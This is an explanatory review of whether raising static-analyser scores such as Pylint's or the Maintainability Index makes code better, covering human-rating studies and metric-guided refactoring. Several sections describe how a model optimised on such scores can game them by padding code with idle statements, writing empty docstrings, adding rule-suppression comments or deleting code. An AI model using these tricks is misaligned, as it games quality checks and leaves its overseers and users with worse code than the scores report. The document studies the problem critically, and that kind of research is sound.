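# Static-analysis scores as optimisation targets: does raising the score produce code that people judge better?

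## What a static analyser's score is and how it becomes a target

A static analyser is a program that inspects source code without running it and reports breaches of a set of rules. A well-known early example is lint, which Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in 1978 to find doubtful constructions in C programs. Analysers that deal mainly with style, likely mistakes and simple structural faults are still called linters; Pylint and Ruff are two widely used linters for Python. Other analysers, such as Bandit and CodeQL, look for security holes, and some, such as SonarQube, cover many languages and kinds of fault. A finding is one reported breach of one rule at one place in the code. Many tools condense their findings into a single number, the analyser score, which people read as a measure of the code's quality.

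Software teams have long used such scores to monitor their own code. Pylint's *Standard Checkers*, the manual page for the tool's settings, describes an option that makes the program exit with an error when the score falls below a chosen threshold, so that a team can block a change automatically. Teams can now also use the score as a target for language models, which write far more code than people can review line by line. It is a convenient target because it takes almost no computation. Whether the developers who have to read and change the resulting code also find it better depends first of all on what goes into the score.

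### From source code to findings

Take a short Python file that works out a price after a discount:

```python
"""Prices for the shop."""
import os

def process(data, flag):
    if flag == "member":
        result = data * 0.9
    elif flag == "staff":
        result = data * 0.7
    else:
        result = data
    return result
```

The analyser first parses the file into an abstract syntax tree, in which each element of the program (an import, a function, a condition) is a node, with the elements it contains below it. Then it walks through the tree. Pylint's walk is depth-first, so it follows each branch to the end before starting the next. At every node, Pylint runs the checkers for that kind of node, which are small programs that test a condition and emit a message if the code fails. The example checker in Pylint's *How to Write a Checker* looks at `return` statements with a constant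 value and emits a message if an earlier `return` in the same function has an equal constant.

Most rules are about as simple as that one. The table shows five rules applied to the file above, three from Pylint's standard list and two from the list Astral publishes for its tool, Ruff.

| Rule | What triggers it | Result for this file |
|---|---|---|
| unused-import (Pylint W0611) | The file imports something and never uses it | One finding, for `os` |
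| missing-function-docstring (Pylint C0116) | A function has no docstring, the description under its first line | One finding |
| too-many-branches (Pylint R0912) | A function has more branches than the limit, which is 12 by default | None, since the function has three |
| missing-type-function-argument (Ruff ANN001) | A parameter has no annotation stating its type | Two findings, for `data` and `flag` |
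| missing-return-type-undocumented-public-function (Ruff ANN201) | A public function does not state the type of its result | One finding |

If a team lowered the limit on branches to two, the same function would produce one more finding. A score therefore depends on both the code and the configuration, and scores from different configurations are not comparable.

Rules also differ in severity. Pylint sorts its messages into five main categories, shown by the first letter of each message's code: C for a broken programming convention, R for poor structure that calls for refactoring, W for a Python-specific problem that warrants a warning, E for a probable bug, and F for a fatal problem that stopped the analysis. The missing docstring is a C message, and the unused import is a W message.

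### What the rules can and cannot see

Rules work well on facts that the syntax tree contains. For example, Pylint flags undefined names, unreachable code after a `return`, and calls that pass more arguments than the function accepts, all of which few reviewers would defend.

Pylint can't tell whether a name describes what the code does. It compares each name with a naming style (for functions and variables, lower-case words joined by underscores) and with a short list of banned names such as `foo` and `bar`. The names `process`, `data` and `flag` all pass, but a colleague would object to all three, because the function applies a discount to a price and `flag` holds the kind of customer. Naming the function `load_image` would also pass, even though it loads no image.

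Docstrings have the same weakness. Pylint's developers wrote a separate rule against empty docstrings, remarking that otherwise "it would be too easy". The docstring "Process the data." satisfies both rules but gives the reader no information. Annotations can be just as uninformative. If `process` is annotated as taking two values of type `object` and returning an `object`, it satisfies Ruff's two annotation rules. A type checker, a separate tool that tests whether the declared types fit together, would report an error because an arbitrary object can't be multiplied by 0.9. Astral's *missing-return-type-undocumented-public-function (ANN201)* justifies the rule partly by the bugs that annotations help to catch alongside a type checker, so without one the rule loses a good part of its purpose.

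Design is even harder for a static analyser to judge. The discount rates might belong in a table that the shop's staff can edit, or another part of the project might already calculate them. Pylint can report similar lines in several files, but it misses two functions that do the same job with different code. Nor can it judge whether a design suits its purpose, because the syntax tree does not contain that purpose.

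Following a rule can even make code worse. One Pylint rule flags comparisons with an empty list, which programmers are meant to replace with a test of whether the value counts as true. According to Pylint's documentation, following this rule blindly in weakly typed code can create bugs that are hard to trace, because zero and `None` also count as false.

### How findings become a number

Pylint's manual gives the default formula as a line of Python. In ordinary notation it is

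score = max(0, 10 − 10 × (5E + W + R + C) / S)

where E, W, R and C are the numbers of errors, warnings, refactoring messages and convention messages, and S is the number of statements. A fatal message sets the score to zero. The weights mean that one probable bug costs as much as five missing docstrings. The floor at zero is a later addition: as Pylint's list of frequent questions explains, the default score had no lower bound before version 2.13.0, and badly written files received negative marks.

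The example file has eight statements (an import, a function definition, two conditions, three assignments and a `return`) and two Pylint findings, so it scores 10 − 10 × 2/8 = 7.5. A file with 20 statements and six convention or warning findings scores 10 − 10 × 6/20 = 7.0. Adding 20 useless statements that breach no rule raises its score to 10 − 10 × 6/40 = 8.5, even though all six faults remain and the reader has twice as many statements to read.

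Adding m clean statements to a file of S statements multiplies the deduction by S/(S + m), so with enough padding the score of any file without fatal messages approaches 10. Adding 20 idle statements to the original file raises its score to 8.5, the same score it would get from repairing three of its six findings. Adding four idle statements raises the score as much as the first repair would.

The padding has to avoid breaking the other rules. Pylint reports statements without effect, unused variables, and assignments of a variable to itself, so a bare `total` or a line such as `total = total` would add findings. A line such as `total = total + 0` breaks none of the standard rules. The default limit of 50 statements per function limits the padding in any one function, but more can go into other functions.

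Pylint's score is based on the number of findings per statement, so making code more concise can also lower it. If a developer rewrites the 20-statement file more neatly, removing ten clean statements but leaving the six findings, the score drops from 7.0 to 4.0, though most readers would prefer the shorter version.

Other scores add up the findings, sometimes with weights for severity, as researchers in Bristol did when they trained a model on such a score. Padding the code doesn't improve a total, because it removes no findings and each new line may add one. A total instead favours shorter code, which is often welcome, but this has no natural stopping point because an empty file has no findings. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving code that language models write, records a case in which deleted code received a perfect maintainability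 score.

Suppressing findings can also raise both kinds of score. A programmer can switch off a Pylint rule with a comment in the source file, which is useful when the rule raises a false alarm. Pylint has informational messages that report such comments, but they are off by default, and the formula gives them no weight even when they are on. A model that learned to write these comments could clear its findings without otherwise changing the program.

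Some scores rest on measurements of the code's structure instead of breaches of rules. Three of them recur in the research:

- **Cyclomatic complexity**, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a simple function it equals the number of decision points plus one, so `process`, with its two conditions, has a value of 3.
- **Cognitive complexity**, which SonarSource, the maker of SonarQube, introduced in 2017, estimates how hard the code is to follow by adding points for breaks in the linear flow and extra points for nesting. Three simple conditions one after another score 3 and the same three nested inside each other score 6, while cyclomatic complexity is 4 both times.
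- **The Maintainability Index** combines the number of lines L, the cyclomatic complexity G and the Halstead volume V, a measure of size based on counts of operators and operands. A common form is 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L, and higher values are meant to indicate code that is easier to maintain.

The Maintainability Index depends on the logarithm of L, so halving the number of lines adds about 11 points even if nothing else in the formula changes. The metrics also don't always agree with one another. Kadam notes that in the experiments with MaintainCoder, a system for generating maintainable code, the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions. The choice of metric therefore partly determines what counts as an improvement.

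### How the score becomes a target

An analyser score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the property they want. While it only describes code written for other reasons, its flaws cause measurement errors. It becomes a target once a procedure favours code for scoring well, and its flaws then also affect what gets written.

The mildest such procedure is selection, usually called best-of-n. A model writes n solutions to the same task, the analyser ranks them, and the user keeps the top one. The model itself does not change, so selection can only find what the model already produces occasionally. The optimisation pressure still grows with n. Suppose one solution in twenty contains a quirk, such as padding, that raises its score above every solution without it. The chance that at least one such solution is present, and so wins, is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, with four solutions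 and about 56% with sixteen. In experiments of his own, Kadam found a broadly similar problem with correctness when he ran best-of-n with a ranking rule that gave weight to analyser findings. On the two models he tested from Google's Gemma family, the chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples rose.

In an analyser loop, the analyser checks a first draft, a script inserts the findings into a new prompt, and the model revises the code. The cycle repeats until the analyser has nothing to report or the budget runs out. Unlike selection, this gives the model the rule and line of each violation. That helps when the rule points to a real fault, but it also points the model to the smallest edit that silences the message, such as adding the docstring "Process the data." Careful designs add a correctness gate, which rejects any revision that fails the tests. In a loop by Blyth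 and colleagues that Kadam describes, a failed test sets a candidate's fitness to minus infinity, so no reduction in findings can make up for it. Such a gate protects what the program does but doesn't check whether the code has become easier to read.

Training reaches deepest, because it alters the model's weights and so affects code that no analyser will ever check. In reinforcement learning the model produces solutions, each solution receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high rewards become more likely. A popular variant is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It works in four steps:

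1. The model writes a group of solutions to one task.
2. The analyser scores each solution.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage, which expresses how much better or worse it did than its siblings.
4. The procedure makes the choices that led to solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, within limits on how far a single step may move the model.

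In a hypothetical group of four solutions, two match the earlier 20-statement file and score 7.0. In the third, the model has repaired three findings, and in the fourth it has repaired none but added 20 idle statements. Both score 8.5. The average is 7.75 and the standard deviation is 0.75, which gives advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update therefore reinforces the repair and the padding equally. If padding is easier to produce, the model will sample it more often, and over thousands of tasks its output will shift towards padding.

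Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises the reward in ways that do not serve the purpose for which people chose it. The arithmetic above does not depend on the model being cunning, though the term suggests that it is. Selection and loops can go wrong in the same way, although neither involves a reward in the strict sense.

GRPO also shows why an analyser score appeals to people who train models. If all solutions in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This often happens with test-based rewards on hard problems, where every attempt fails. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, therefore tried Pylint's overall score as the only reward. Failed programs can still get different scores, and scoring them this way saves the time needed to run them. They trained DiffuCoder, a model that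 fills in a program over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, it solved 67.1% with the Pylint reward and 53.9% with a reward from tests. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, the gap was much smaller, 15.5% against 14.9%. The large gain on HumanEval suggests that some of what Pylint penalises makes code less likely to work. The evaluation measured the number of problems solved, so it doesn't show whether the code became more readable.

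The Pylint formula can also fail to distinguish bad code from worse code during training. Any file whose weighted findings equal or exceed its number of statements scores zero, so a 20-statement file with four errors gets the same score as one with eight.

### Predicting quality and producing it

Before anyone trained a language model on an analyser, research on software metrics had already distinguished metrics that correlate with code quality from metrics that developers can change to improve it. In *Do internal software quality tools measure validated metrics?*, Nilson, Antinyan and Gren (2019) reviewed 292 papers that examined 30 code metrics. They checked whether each metric consistently correlated with something that matters outside the code, such as defects or maintenance effort. They also required that a developer be able to change the metric in order to improve the code. The number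 of lines fails this second test because, although long programs have more defects, a program needs its lines, and cutting them doesn't remove the defects. Nilson and colleagues excluded cyclomatic complexity on similar grounds and were left with twelve metrics. SonarQube offered 59 metrics at the time, but none of those twelve.

This is more an argument than a demonstration, because Nilson and colleagues did not change any metric to see what followed. They concede that even for the twelve, they assume a causal link that correlation cannot establish. The condition is still sound, and it applies directly to analyser scores.

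Even if, among the programs people ordinarily write, those with higher analyser scores tend to be ones that experienced developers would judge better, raising the average score may not raise average quality. Rewriting those programs, or training a model to write new ones, can break whatever linked the score to quality. In ordinary projects, for example, a docstring may well be a sign of a careful author who also chose good names and kept the functions short. A tool that writes "Process the data." under every function line adds docstrings without improving anything else. Theory describes how proxies behave when they are optimised, but whether raising a given analyser's score improves quality has to be tested by experiment.

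Raising a score can also improve code even when the score correlates only weakly with developers' judgements. The number of unused imports is probably a poor predictor of what a developer thinks of a file as a whole, yet deleting them is nearly always a small improvement. A correlation on existing code, whether weak or strong, therefore doesn't prove whether raising the score helps.

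## Analyser scores compared with developers' judgements of existing code

Correlations on existing code measure how closely a score agrees with developers' judgement before anyone optimises the score. Researchers usually give people short pieces of code, record how they rate the code or how well they cope with it, and compare the results with metrics calculated from the same code. Most of these studies use structural metrics, such as cyclomatic complexity. Fewer compare human ratings directly with an analyser's findings.

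### Metrics and understandability

The broadest test came from Simone Scalabrino and colleagues, who in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019) gave 50 Java methods to 63 professional developers. The developers rated how understandable the methods were and answered questions about them, and the researchers recorded how long they took. The researchers then compared these measurements with 121 metrics. Some described the code, such as its length, and others described its documentation or the developers' own experience. None of the 121 captured understandability well. According to Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, only one of them correlated even weakly with time, at 0.11, and only eight correlated weakly with the ratings, the strongest at −0.13. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none.)

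Scalabrino and colleagues repeated the study with a larger sample and got the same result. Combinations of metrics did somewhat better. Asher Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data with other statistical methods and found a small but significant correlation between features of the code and understandability. They thought a useful metric was possible but that confirming this would take more data.

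SonarSource designed cognitive complexity specifically to measure understandability, which none of those 121 metrics was designed to do. To test it, Muñoz Barón and colleagues used data from earlier experiments. Their literature search returned 7,068 papers, of which 28 were suitable, and the reference lists of those papers led them to another 28. They could obtain usable code and data for ten experiments, which together contained about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets in Java, C, C++, C#, Scala and JavaScript. Some participants worked out what a program would print, while others looked for a bug, filled in missing parts or rated the code.

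The researchers calculated each snippet's cognitive complexity with SonarQube and averaged the human measurements for it. They correlated the complexity scores with these averages within each experiment, then pooled the correlations using a model that allows the true correlation to differ between experiments.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Snippets | Pooled correlation with cognitive complexity | Range across experiments |
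|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Rated ease of understanding | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Share of correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

All four pooled correlations have the expected sign. People spent longer on code with higher cognitive complexity and found it somewhat harder, but they made hardly any more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that participants made up for the difficulty by taking more time. If so, the metric reflects the effort of reading code more than how well people understand it. One experiment also scanned participants' brains, and the pooled correlation for the scans was zero, though with only 12 snippets.

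The ranges are so wide that the pooled figures are a poor guide to any particular setting. Six of the ten experiments used only students, and nearly all the snippets were simple. Only two experiments included snippets with a cognitive complexity above 15, SonarQube's default limit for a function, so there is least evidence about the functions that SonarQube would flag as too complex.

Later work has not shown cognitive complexity to be clearly better than the older cyclomatic complexity. Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2023), in *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability*, asked 216 developers with one to four years of Java experience to rate 12 classes from Apache projects without showing them the complexity values. Both metrics modestly predicted how understandable the developers found a class, but neither predicted how severe they thought its problems were. With 216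 raters, the average rating of each class is fairly precise, but 12 classes is a small sample to generalise from.

Some of those classes scored very differently on the two metrics. One had a cyclomatic complexity of 110 and a cognitive complexity of zero. This can happen when a class contains many short methods with no branches, because each method adds one to cyclomatic complexity and nothing to cognitive complexity. Unlike a reward for low cognitive complexity, a reward for low cyclomatic complexity would give a model an incentive to merge or drop such methods.

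### What a correlation predicts about two programs

Best-of-n selection, analyser loops and training all use a score to prefer one program to another, so it helps to translate a correlation into a statement about pairs. Suppose that scores and ratings both follow a normal distribution and correlate at r. If someone draws two programs at random, the chance that the one with the better score also has the better rating is

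1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With no correlation, the better-scoring of two snippets has a 50% chance of being the one that people rate as easier. For the correlations in the table, ignoring their signs, the chance is 54% at 0.13, 59% at 0.29 and 68% at 0.54. Choosing the snippet with the lower cognitive complexity would therefore pick the one that people rate as easier about six times in ten.

The chance that developers also judge the better-scoring code to be better rises with the gap between the two scores. For a gap of d standard deviations, the chance is Φ(rd/√(2(1 − r²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.29, it is 54% for a gap of half a standard deviation and 67% for a gap of two. A weakly correlated score is therefore more useful for finding the worst files in a project than for choosing between two similar solutions.

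Even these figures flatter the score if the aim is to please one particular reader. Muñoz Barón and colleagues correlated complexity with averages over many people, and averaging removes much of the disagreement between them. If a score correlates at r with the average of k raters, and any two raters correlate with each other at ρ, then its correlation with a single rater is

r × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

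For example, if ten raters' scores correlate with each other at 0.3, an analyser score that correlates at 0.29 with their average correlates at only 0.18 with a single rater's scores. The chance that the analyser picks the preferred program of two falls from 59% for the average to 56% for the single rater.

The snippets in these experiments also did different jobs, and a harder job tends to produce code that is both more complex and harder to read. When a model writes sixteen solutions to one task, the task's difficulty is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The correlation between analyser scores and developers' judgements could therefore be much lower within such a group than across a mixed collection of programs. It could also be higher, if differences between tasks had been hiding a real effect of style. Experiments on mixed snippets can't distinguish these cases.

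### Code size

Long code takes longer to read and tends to contain more branches, variables and findings, so almost any two measurements that grow with length will correlate. A metric may therefore seem to match developers' judgements because it rises with the number of lines.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source repositories and had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen write their own versions from the docstrings. They ran a static analyser for each language (Pylint, PMD and Clang-Tidy) and correlated the number of findings with metrics of the code's structure. No one rated the functions, so the results show how well two kinds of automatic measurement agree with each other, not whether either agrees with people's judgements.

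In human-written Java, cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and Halstead volume each correlated with the number of findings at about 0.49, and the Maintainability Index at −0.51. When the researchers held the number of lines constant, these correlations shrank to 0.13, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.01 respectively. The correlations for human-written Python and C shrank similarly.

The arithmetic of this adjustment explains why the drop can be so steep. The correlation between complexity c and findings f, with length l held constant, is

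(r_cf − r_cl × r_fl) / √((1 − r_cl²)(1 − r_fl²))

In the Java data, length and findings correlated at 0.55. If complexity and length correlated at 0.85, a made-up but plausible value, controlling for length would reduce a raw correlation of 0.49 between complexity and findings to (0.49 − 0.85 × 0.55)/0.44, or about 0.05. Length would then account for nearly all of the original relationship.

For anyone choosing a target, the adjusted figure is more useful than the raw one because it shows whether the metric adds anything to a count of lines. The adjustment may remove too much, since tangled logic often makes code longer, and 200 lines take more work to read than 50. Nilson and colleagues had already rejected line counts as a target, arguing that a program needs its lines. The same objection applies to a complexity metric if it mostly measures length.

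This also casts doubt on the most encouraging number in the meta-analysis, the correlation of 0.54 between cognitive complexity and time. Muñoz Barón and colleagues did not hold snippet length constant, so some of that correlation probably reflects longer snippets taking longer to read, though it is impossible to tell how much from the pooled figures.

Size matters even more in comparisons between human and AI-written code. Improta and colleagues found that the AI-written functions had roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human ones. Functions like these will do better on a score that rewards low complexity, whether they are short because they are neat or because they leave out error handling. The researchers attribute the models' better Maintainability Index to this compression, not to better engineering.

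A relationship that holds for human code can reverse for a model's code. Among the Python functions from DeepSeek-Coder, a higher Maintainability Index went with more findings about the design of functions and classes, with a correlation of 0.49 after adjusting for size. The model often produced simple class scaffolding and unused elements, which score well on the index but break several of Pylint's design rules. Choosing the index as a target because higher scores went with fewer findings in human code would have rewarded this habit.

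### Whether metrics measure the properties in their names

Developers often assume that a metric measures what it is named after, so they take a "cohesion" score as evidence of how well the parts of a class belong together. Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026) tested whether such assumptions are justified in *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*. They reasoned that metrics of the same property should rise and fall together from one class to the next. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of measurements that do this and estimates how closely each one follows its group.

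The study collected 63 metrics of Java classes from three commonly used tools. A first analysis of 1,279 classes in the Apache Maven project suggested six groups of metrics: size, cohesion, two kinds of coupling (how much a class uses others and how much others use it) and two kinds of inheritance. A second analysis checked these groups on about 100,000 classes from 22 other projects. Of the 63 metrics, 24 followed the property they were supposed to measure. Ten followed none of the properties, ten followed the wrong one, and ten passed the first analysis but were only weakly linked to their group in the second. The validity of the remaining nine is still open because they were too similar to other metrics for the method to handle.

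One of the failures was LCOM2, a well-known measure of poor cohesion, which tracked class size. If a team used it as a target, a model could improve its score by writing smaller classes, whether or not their parts belonged together. In the same study, tools gave different values for metrics with the same name. Two tools' values for the depth of a class in its inheritance tree, a simple count by definition, correlated at only 0.27. Code from a model trained on one tool's version of a metric could therefore score quite differently on another's, even if the written definition were the same.

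The 24 successes also call for some caution. More than half of the metrics that survived the first analysis measure size, and their success shows little more than that different ways of counting lines, statements and methods agree. Arif and colleagues also left out class-level scores that sum cyclomatic complexity over methods, and they report no overall measure of model fit. No developer judged any of the classes, so a metric can pass this test and measure coupling well without indicating whether a team would find the code better.

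### Whole-tool scores and expert ratings

Commercial analysers combine many rules and metrics, so they may not share the weakness of single metrics. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024), by Markus Borg and colleagues, compares several such scores with human assessments of maintainability in the MainData dataset. The scores include SonarQube's, Microsoft's version of the Maintainability Index, and Code Health, which is produced by the commercial analyser CodeScene. Borg works for CodeScene, and his co-author Adam Tornhill founded the company.

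The comparison uses F1 to measure how well each score identifies code that is hard to maintain. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged files that really are hard to maintain, and recall, the share of hard-to-maintain files that the tool flags. A tool needs both to be high to get a high F1. For example, if experts consider 20 of 100 files hard to maintain, a tool that flags 60 files, including 18 of those 20, has a recall of 0.9 but a precision of only 0.3, and its F1 is 0.45. A tool that flags 15 files, including 12 of the 20, has an F1 of 0.69, although it misses more of the hard-to-maintain files.

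Code Health did better on this measure than the average human expert. This is possible because the reference labels come from several experts, and any one of them may disagree with the consensus. The Maintainability Index was moderately accurate. SonarQube produced many false positives, the "ghost echoes" of the title.

Code Health's win needs independent confirmation more than the other results do, because Borg and colleagues were testing their own product. However, they published a replication package, and they report that an earlier machine-learning model by Bertrand and colleagues scored slightly higher than Code Health on another measure, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problem file above a randomly chosen sound one, so it has the same meaning as the percentages for pairs of programs given earlier. Code Health has a practical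 advantage over the learned model because it is based on specific faults in the code that a developer can repair.

False positives do more harm in an optimisation target than in a report. A developer reading a report can skip the findings that don't matter, but a model trained to reduce the number of findings will try to remove them all, starting with the unimportant ones if those are easier. If most of the flagged files were already acceptable to experts, much of the improvement in the score would come from changes that no expert had asked for.

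In Improta and colleagues' data, one disputed Pylint rule accounted for much of the apparent difference in quality between human-written Python functions and those from OpenAI's model. Pylint reported 429,247 findings in the human code and 185,110 in the model's. But 202,259 of the human findings came from a rule against using class members whose names begin with an underscore. By convention such members are internal, though experienced programmers often use them on purpose. Without that rule, the human total falls to about 227,000 and the model's to about 178,000.

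### Readability models and AI-written code

Static measurement should be most likely to match human judgement in models fitted directly to human ratings. Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer built the first of these in 2010, fitting 25 features, such as line length and the number of identifiers, to 120 people's ratings of 100 short code fragments. Code that the model scored as less readable also tended to have more findings from a static bug finder, which is some evidence that analyser findings and perceived readability are related. Daryl Posnett and colleagues later did better with only three features: Halstead volume, the number of lines and a measure of how varied the code's tokens are. Jonathan Dorn added visual patterns and counted English words in names. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) reports that his features reached a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings.

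With a correlation of 0.72, the better-scoring program in a random pair is also the better-rated one 76% of the time. This is well above what single complexity metrics achieve, but the models predict the average rating across developers, so they are less informative about any one developer's judgement. The fragments were also short, about seven lines each in Buse and Weimer's study, so the ratings hardly reflected design.

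Readability models can fail on code unlike the code they were trained on. In *On the Importance and Shortcomings of Code Readability Metrics*, Holst and Dobslaw (2021) rewrote parts of an open-source Java library in a reactive style, in which the programmer describes how data flows through a chain of operations instead of spelling out each step. The rewrite lowered cyclomatic complexity, which should mean better code, but two readability models scored the new version lower. An earlier experiment with students had found reactive programs easier to understand than their conventional equivalents. Holst and Dobslaw suspect that the models penalise the long chained expressions common in this style. They did not ask anyone to rate the rewritten library, so the study cannot show whether the complexity metric or the readability models were right. Other researchers have found that these models often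 miss changes that programmers describe as readability improvements.

AI-written code also differs from the original training data, and agreement seems weaker there. Kadam cites a study in which readability models trained on human code showed only a limited correlation with developers' ratings of AI-generated Java. He also reports figures from CoReEval, a benchmark with human readability ratings. A static model by Scalabrino and colleagues correlated with those ratings at 0.31 in Java, which corresponds to picking the better-rated program of a pair about 60% of the time. Using a language model as the judge instead did not help, as its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.25 in Java and 0.02 in Python.

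*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) compared linter findings with human ratings of the same code in a small experiment. Twenty-one students programmed a Minesweeper game, partly with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, and partly with a human partner, with whom they took turns typing and directing. Five programmers then rated 20 snippets without knowing where they came from. Code that students typed themselves while working with a human partner had 0.54 style errors per line, against 0.21 for the Copilot sessions, yet it received the highest average readability rating, 2.4 out of 4 against 2.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is at most a hint that code with more style errors can still be more readable. Halstead difficulty, a metric intended to measure how hard code is to understand, differed significantly between the conditions, while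 the ratings did not. However, with only 20 snippets, the raters might have missed a real difference.

Low correlations can result from disagreement among raters as well as from flaws in the score. If two raters' judgements correlate at ρ, no score can be expected to correlate with one rater's judgements at more than √ρ, apart from chance, unless it captures that person's individual taste. When ρ is 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In *Back to the Future* (2026), the ratings two people gave 17 AI-generated Java solutions correlated at 0.83, which would leave room for a very accurate score. But the researchers had produced seven of the solutions by asking the model for hard-to-read code, with confusing control flow and meaningless names, and most programmers would spot the difference. Two competent solutions from the same model differ much less, and the raters would probably agree less often on such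 pairs.

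## Automated refactoring guided by metrics

Correlations on unmodified code can't show what happens when a tool changes code to raise a metric. Software engineers began trying this in the 2000s with search-based refactoring. Refactoring restructures a program without changing what it does, for example by moving a method from one class to another. In search-based refactoring, an algorithm makes such changes and keeps those that improve a score, called the fitness function.

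Automated refactoring typically targets higher cohesion, lower coupling or a composite of several metrics, but researchers agree little on how to measure them. In *Search-based Refactoring*, Simons, Singer and White (2015) counted 118 metrics across 23 papers on the subject. Only three individual metrics and one suite appeared in more than one paper.

### The search loop

Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring*, give the procedure for Code-Imp, a tool that refactors Java programs without a developer's help:

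1. The tool parses the program into syntax trees and calculates the metrics.
2. It picks a class at random.
3. It picks one of 14 types of refactoring, such as moving a field (a variable that belongs to a class) up to the parent class, and lists every legal change of that type.
4. It applies one of the listed changes, again at random, and recalculates the metrics.
5. If the fitness function has improved, the tool keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes it.
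6. It works through the other types and classes in the same way and starts again, until it has made the desired number of changes.

This is hill climbing, a search that accepts only improvements. It can get stuck at a program that no single change improves, even if two changes together would. Legal refactorings preserve the program's behaviour, so the search can't raise the score by deleting functions that the program needs.

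A researcher can optimise several metrics at once by adding them up with weights, but then has to decide how much extra coupling a gain in cohesion is worth. A Pareto rule avoids that decision by accepting a change only if it improves at least one metric and worsens none. Mkaouer, Kessentini and colleagues (2015) write in *On the use of many quality attributes for software refactoring* that most earlier work pursued only one or two objectives, although refactoring involves many conflicting ones.

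### Conflicts between metrics of the same property

Even metrics of a single property can conflict. Two cohesion metrics, TCC and LCOM5, both depend on which methods of a class use which of its fields. TCC is the share of method pairs that have a field in common, so higher values are better. LCOM5 measures the lack of cohesion, so lower values are better. Its formula is

(k − u)/(k − 1)

where k is the number of methods and u is the average number of methods that use each field.

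A refactoring can improve cohesion by one metric and worsen it by another. Suppose a class has four methods and two fields, where the first three methods use one field and the last two use the other. Four of the six pairs of methods share a field, so TCC is 0.67. An average of 2.5 methods use each field, so LCOM5 is (4 − 2.5)/3 = 0.5. If the search moves the second field up to the parent class and the metrics ignore inherited fields, only three pairs still share a field. TCC then falls to 0.5, which indicates worse cohesion, while LCOM5 falls to (4 − 3)/3 = 0.33, which indicates better cohesion.

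To find out how often cohesion metrics conflict, Ó Cinnéide and colleagues ran an automated refactoring search on eight Java programs with more than 300,000 lines in total. They used five cohesion metrics and kept any change that improved at least one of them. After each of the 3,453 changes, they compared the metrics in pairs. The two metrics agreed in 45% of the comparisons, and in 17% one changed while the other stayed the same. In the remaining 38%, one improved while the other got worse.

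These percentages probably understate how often the metrics would agree on an unfiltered set of changes, because the search discarded every change that improved none of the five metrics, including those that worsened all five. But anyone who optimises a metric applies the same kind of filter by keeping the changes that improve it. The comparison also ignores how much each metric changed.

In a second experiment, on the graphics program JHotDraw, the researchers used one metric to guide the search and measured another. They accepted a change only if it raised the guiding metric for at least one class and lowered it for none. When they used LSCC, a newer cohesion metric, as the guide, TCC mostly rose with it, with a correlation of 0.8 over 33 changes. When they used versions of both metrics that count inherited methods and fields as part of the class, with TCC as the guide, LSCC tended to fall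 as TCC rose, with a correlation of −0.8 over 91 changes. The seemingly minor choice of whether to count inherited methods and fields thus determined whether optimising one metric tended to raise or lower the other.

The first of these runs also produced a small case of what researchers would now call reward hacking. Towards the end, the search moved a series of fields up to a parent class that had none, and LSCC kept rising while TCC dipped and then stayed level. LSCC rises when a field that only one method uses moves into a parent class whose own LSCC is zero, a change that Ó Cinnéide and colleagues consider harmful in practice. The parent's score can't fall below zero, just as additional errors don't lower a Pylint score that is already zero, so the rule against worsening any class did not prevent the move.

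### Engineers' opinions of the designs

Ó Cinnéide and colleagues did not claim that their refactored programs were better designed. Simons and colleagues asked practising engineers whether such metrics match their idea of a good design. They invited members of two British professional bodies, the Association of C and C++ Users and the British Computer Society, and received 49 usable responses, mostly from very experienced people.

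Each engineer saw one of ten class diagrams, which show a program's classes and the connections between them. Five designs were for a cash machine and five for a cruise booking system. The engineers rated how understandable, reusable and flexible the design was on a seven-point scale. The researchers then correlated the ratings with five metrics, including the number of classes, the number of methods and the number of direct couplings between classes. None of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was between more coupling and lower understandability (−0.27, p = 0.057).

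Simons and colleagues conclude that these metrics alone can't guide a refactoring tool to useful designs, but their data can't rule out a weak relationship. With 49 responses, a correlation must reach about 0.28 in either direction to be significant. If the true value were 0.29, the size that Muñoz Barón and colleagues found between cognitive complexity and rated ease of understanding, the result of a study this small would fail to reach significance about half the time. Each engineer rated only one design, so differences between strict and lenient raters added noise. Experienced engineers had drawn all ten designs by hand, so the study tests the assumption behind search-based refactoring rather than the designs it produces.

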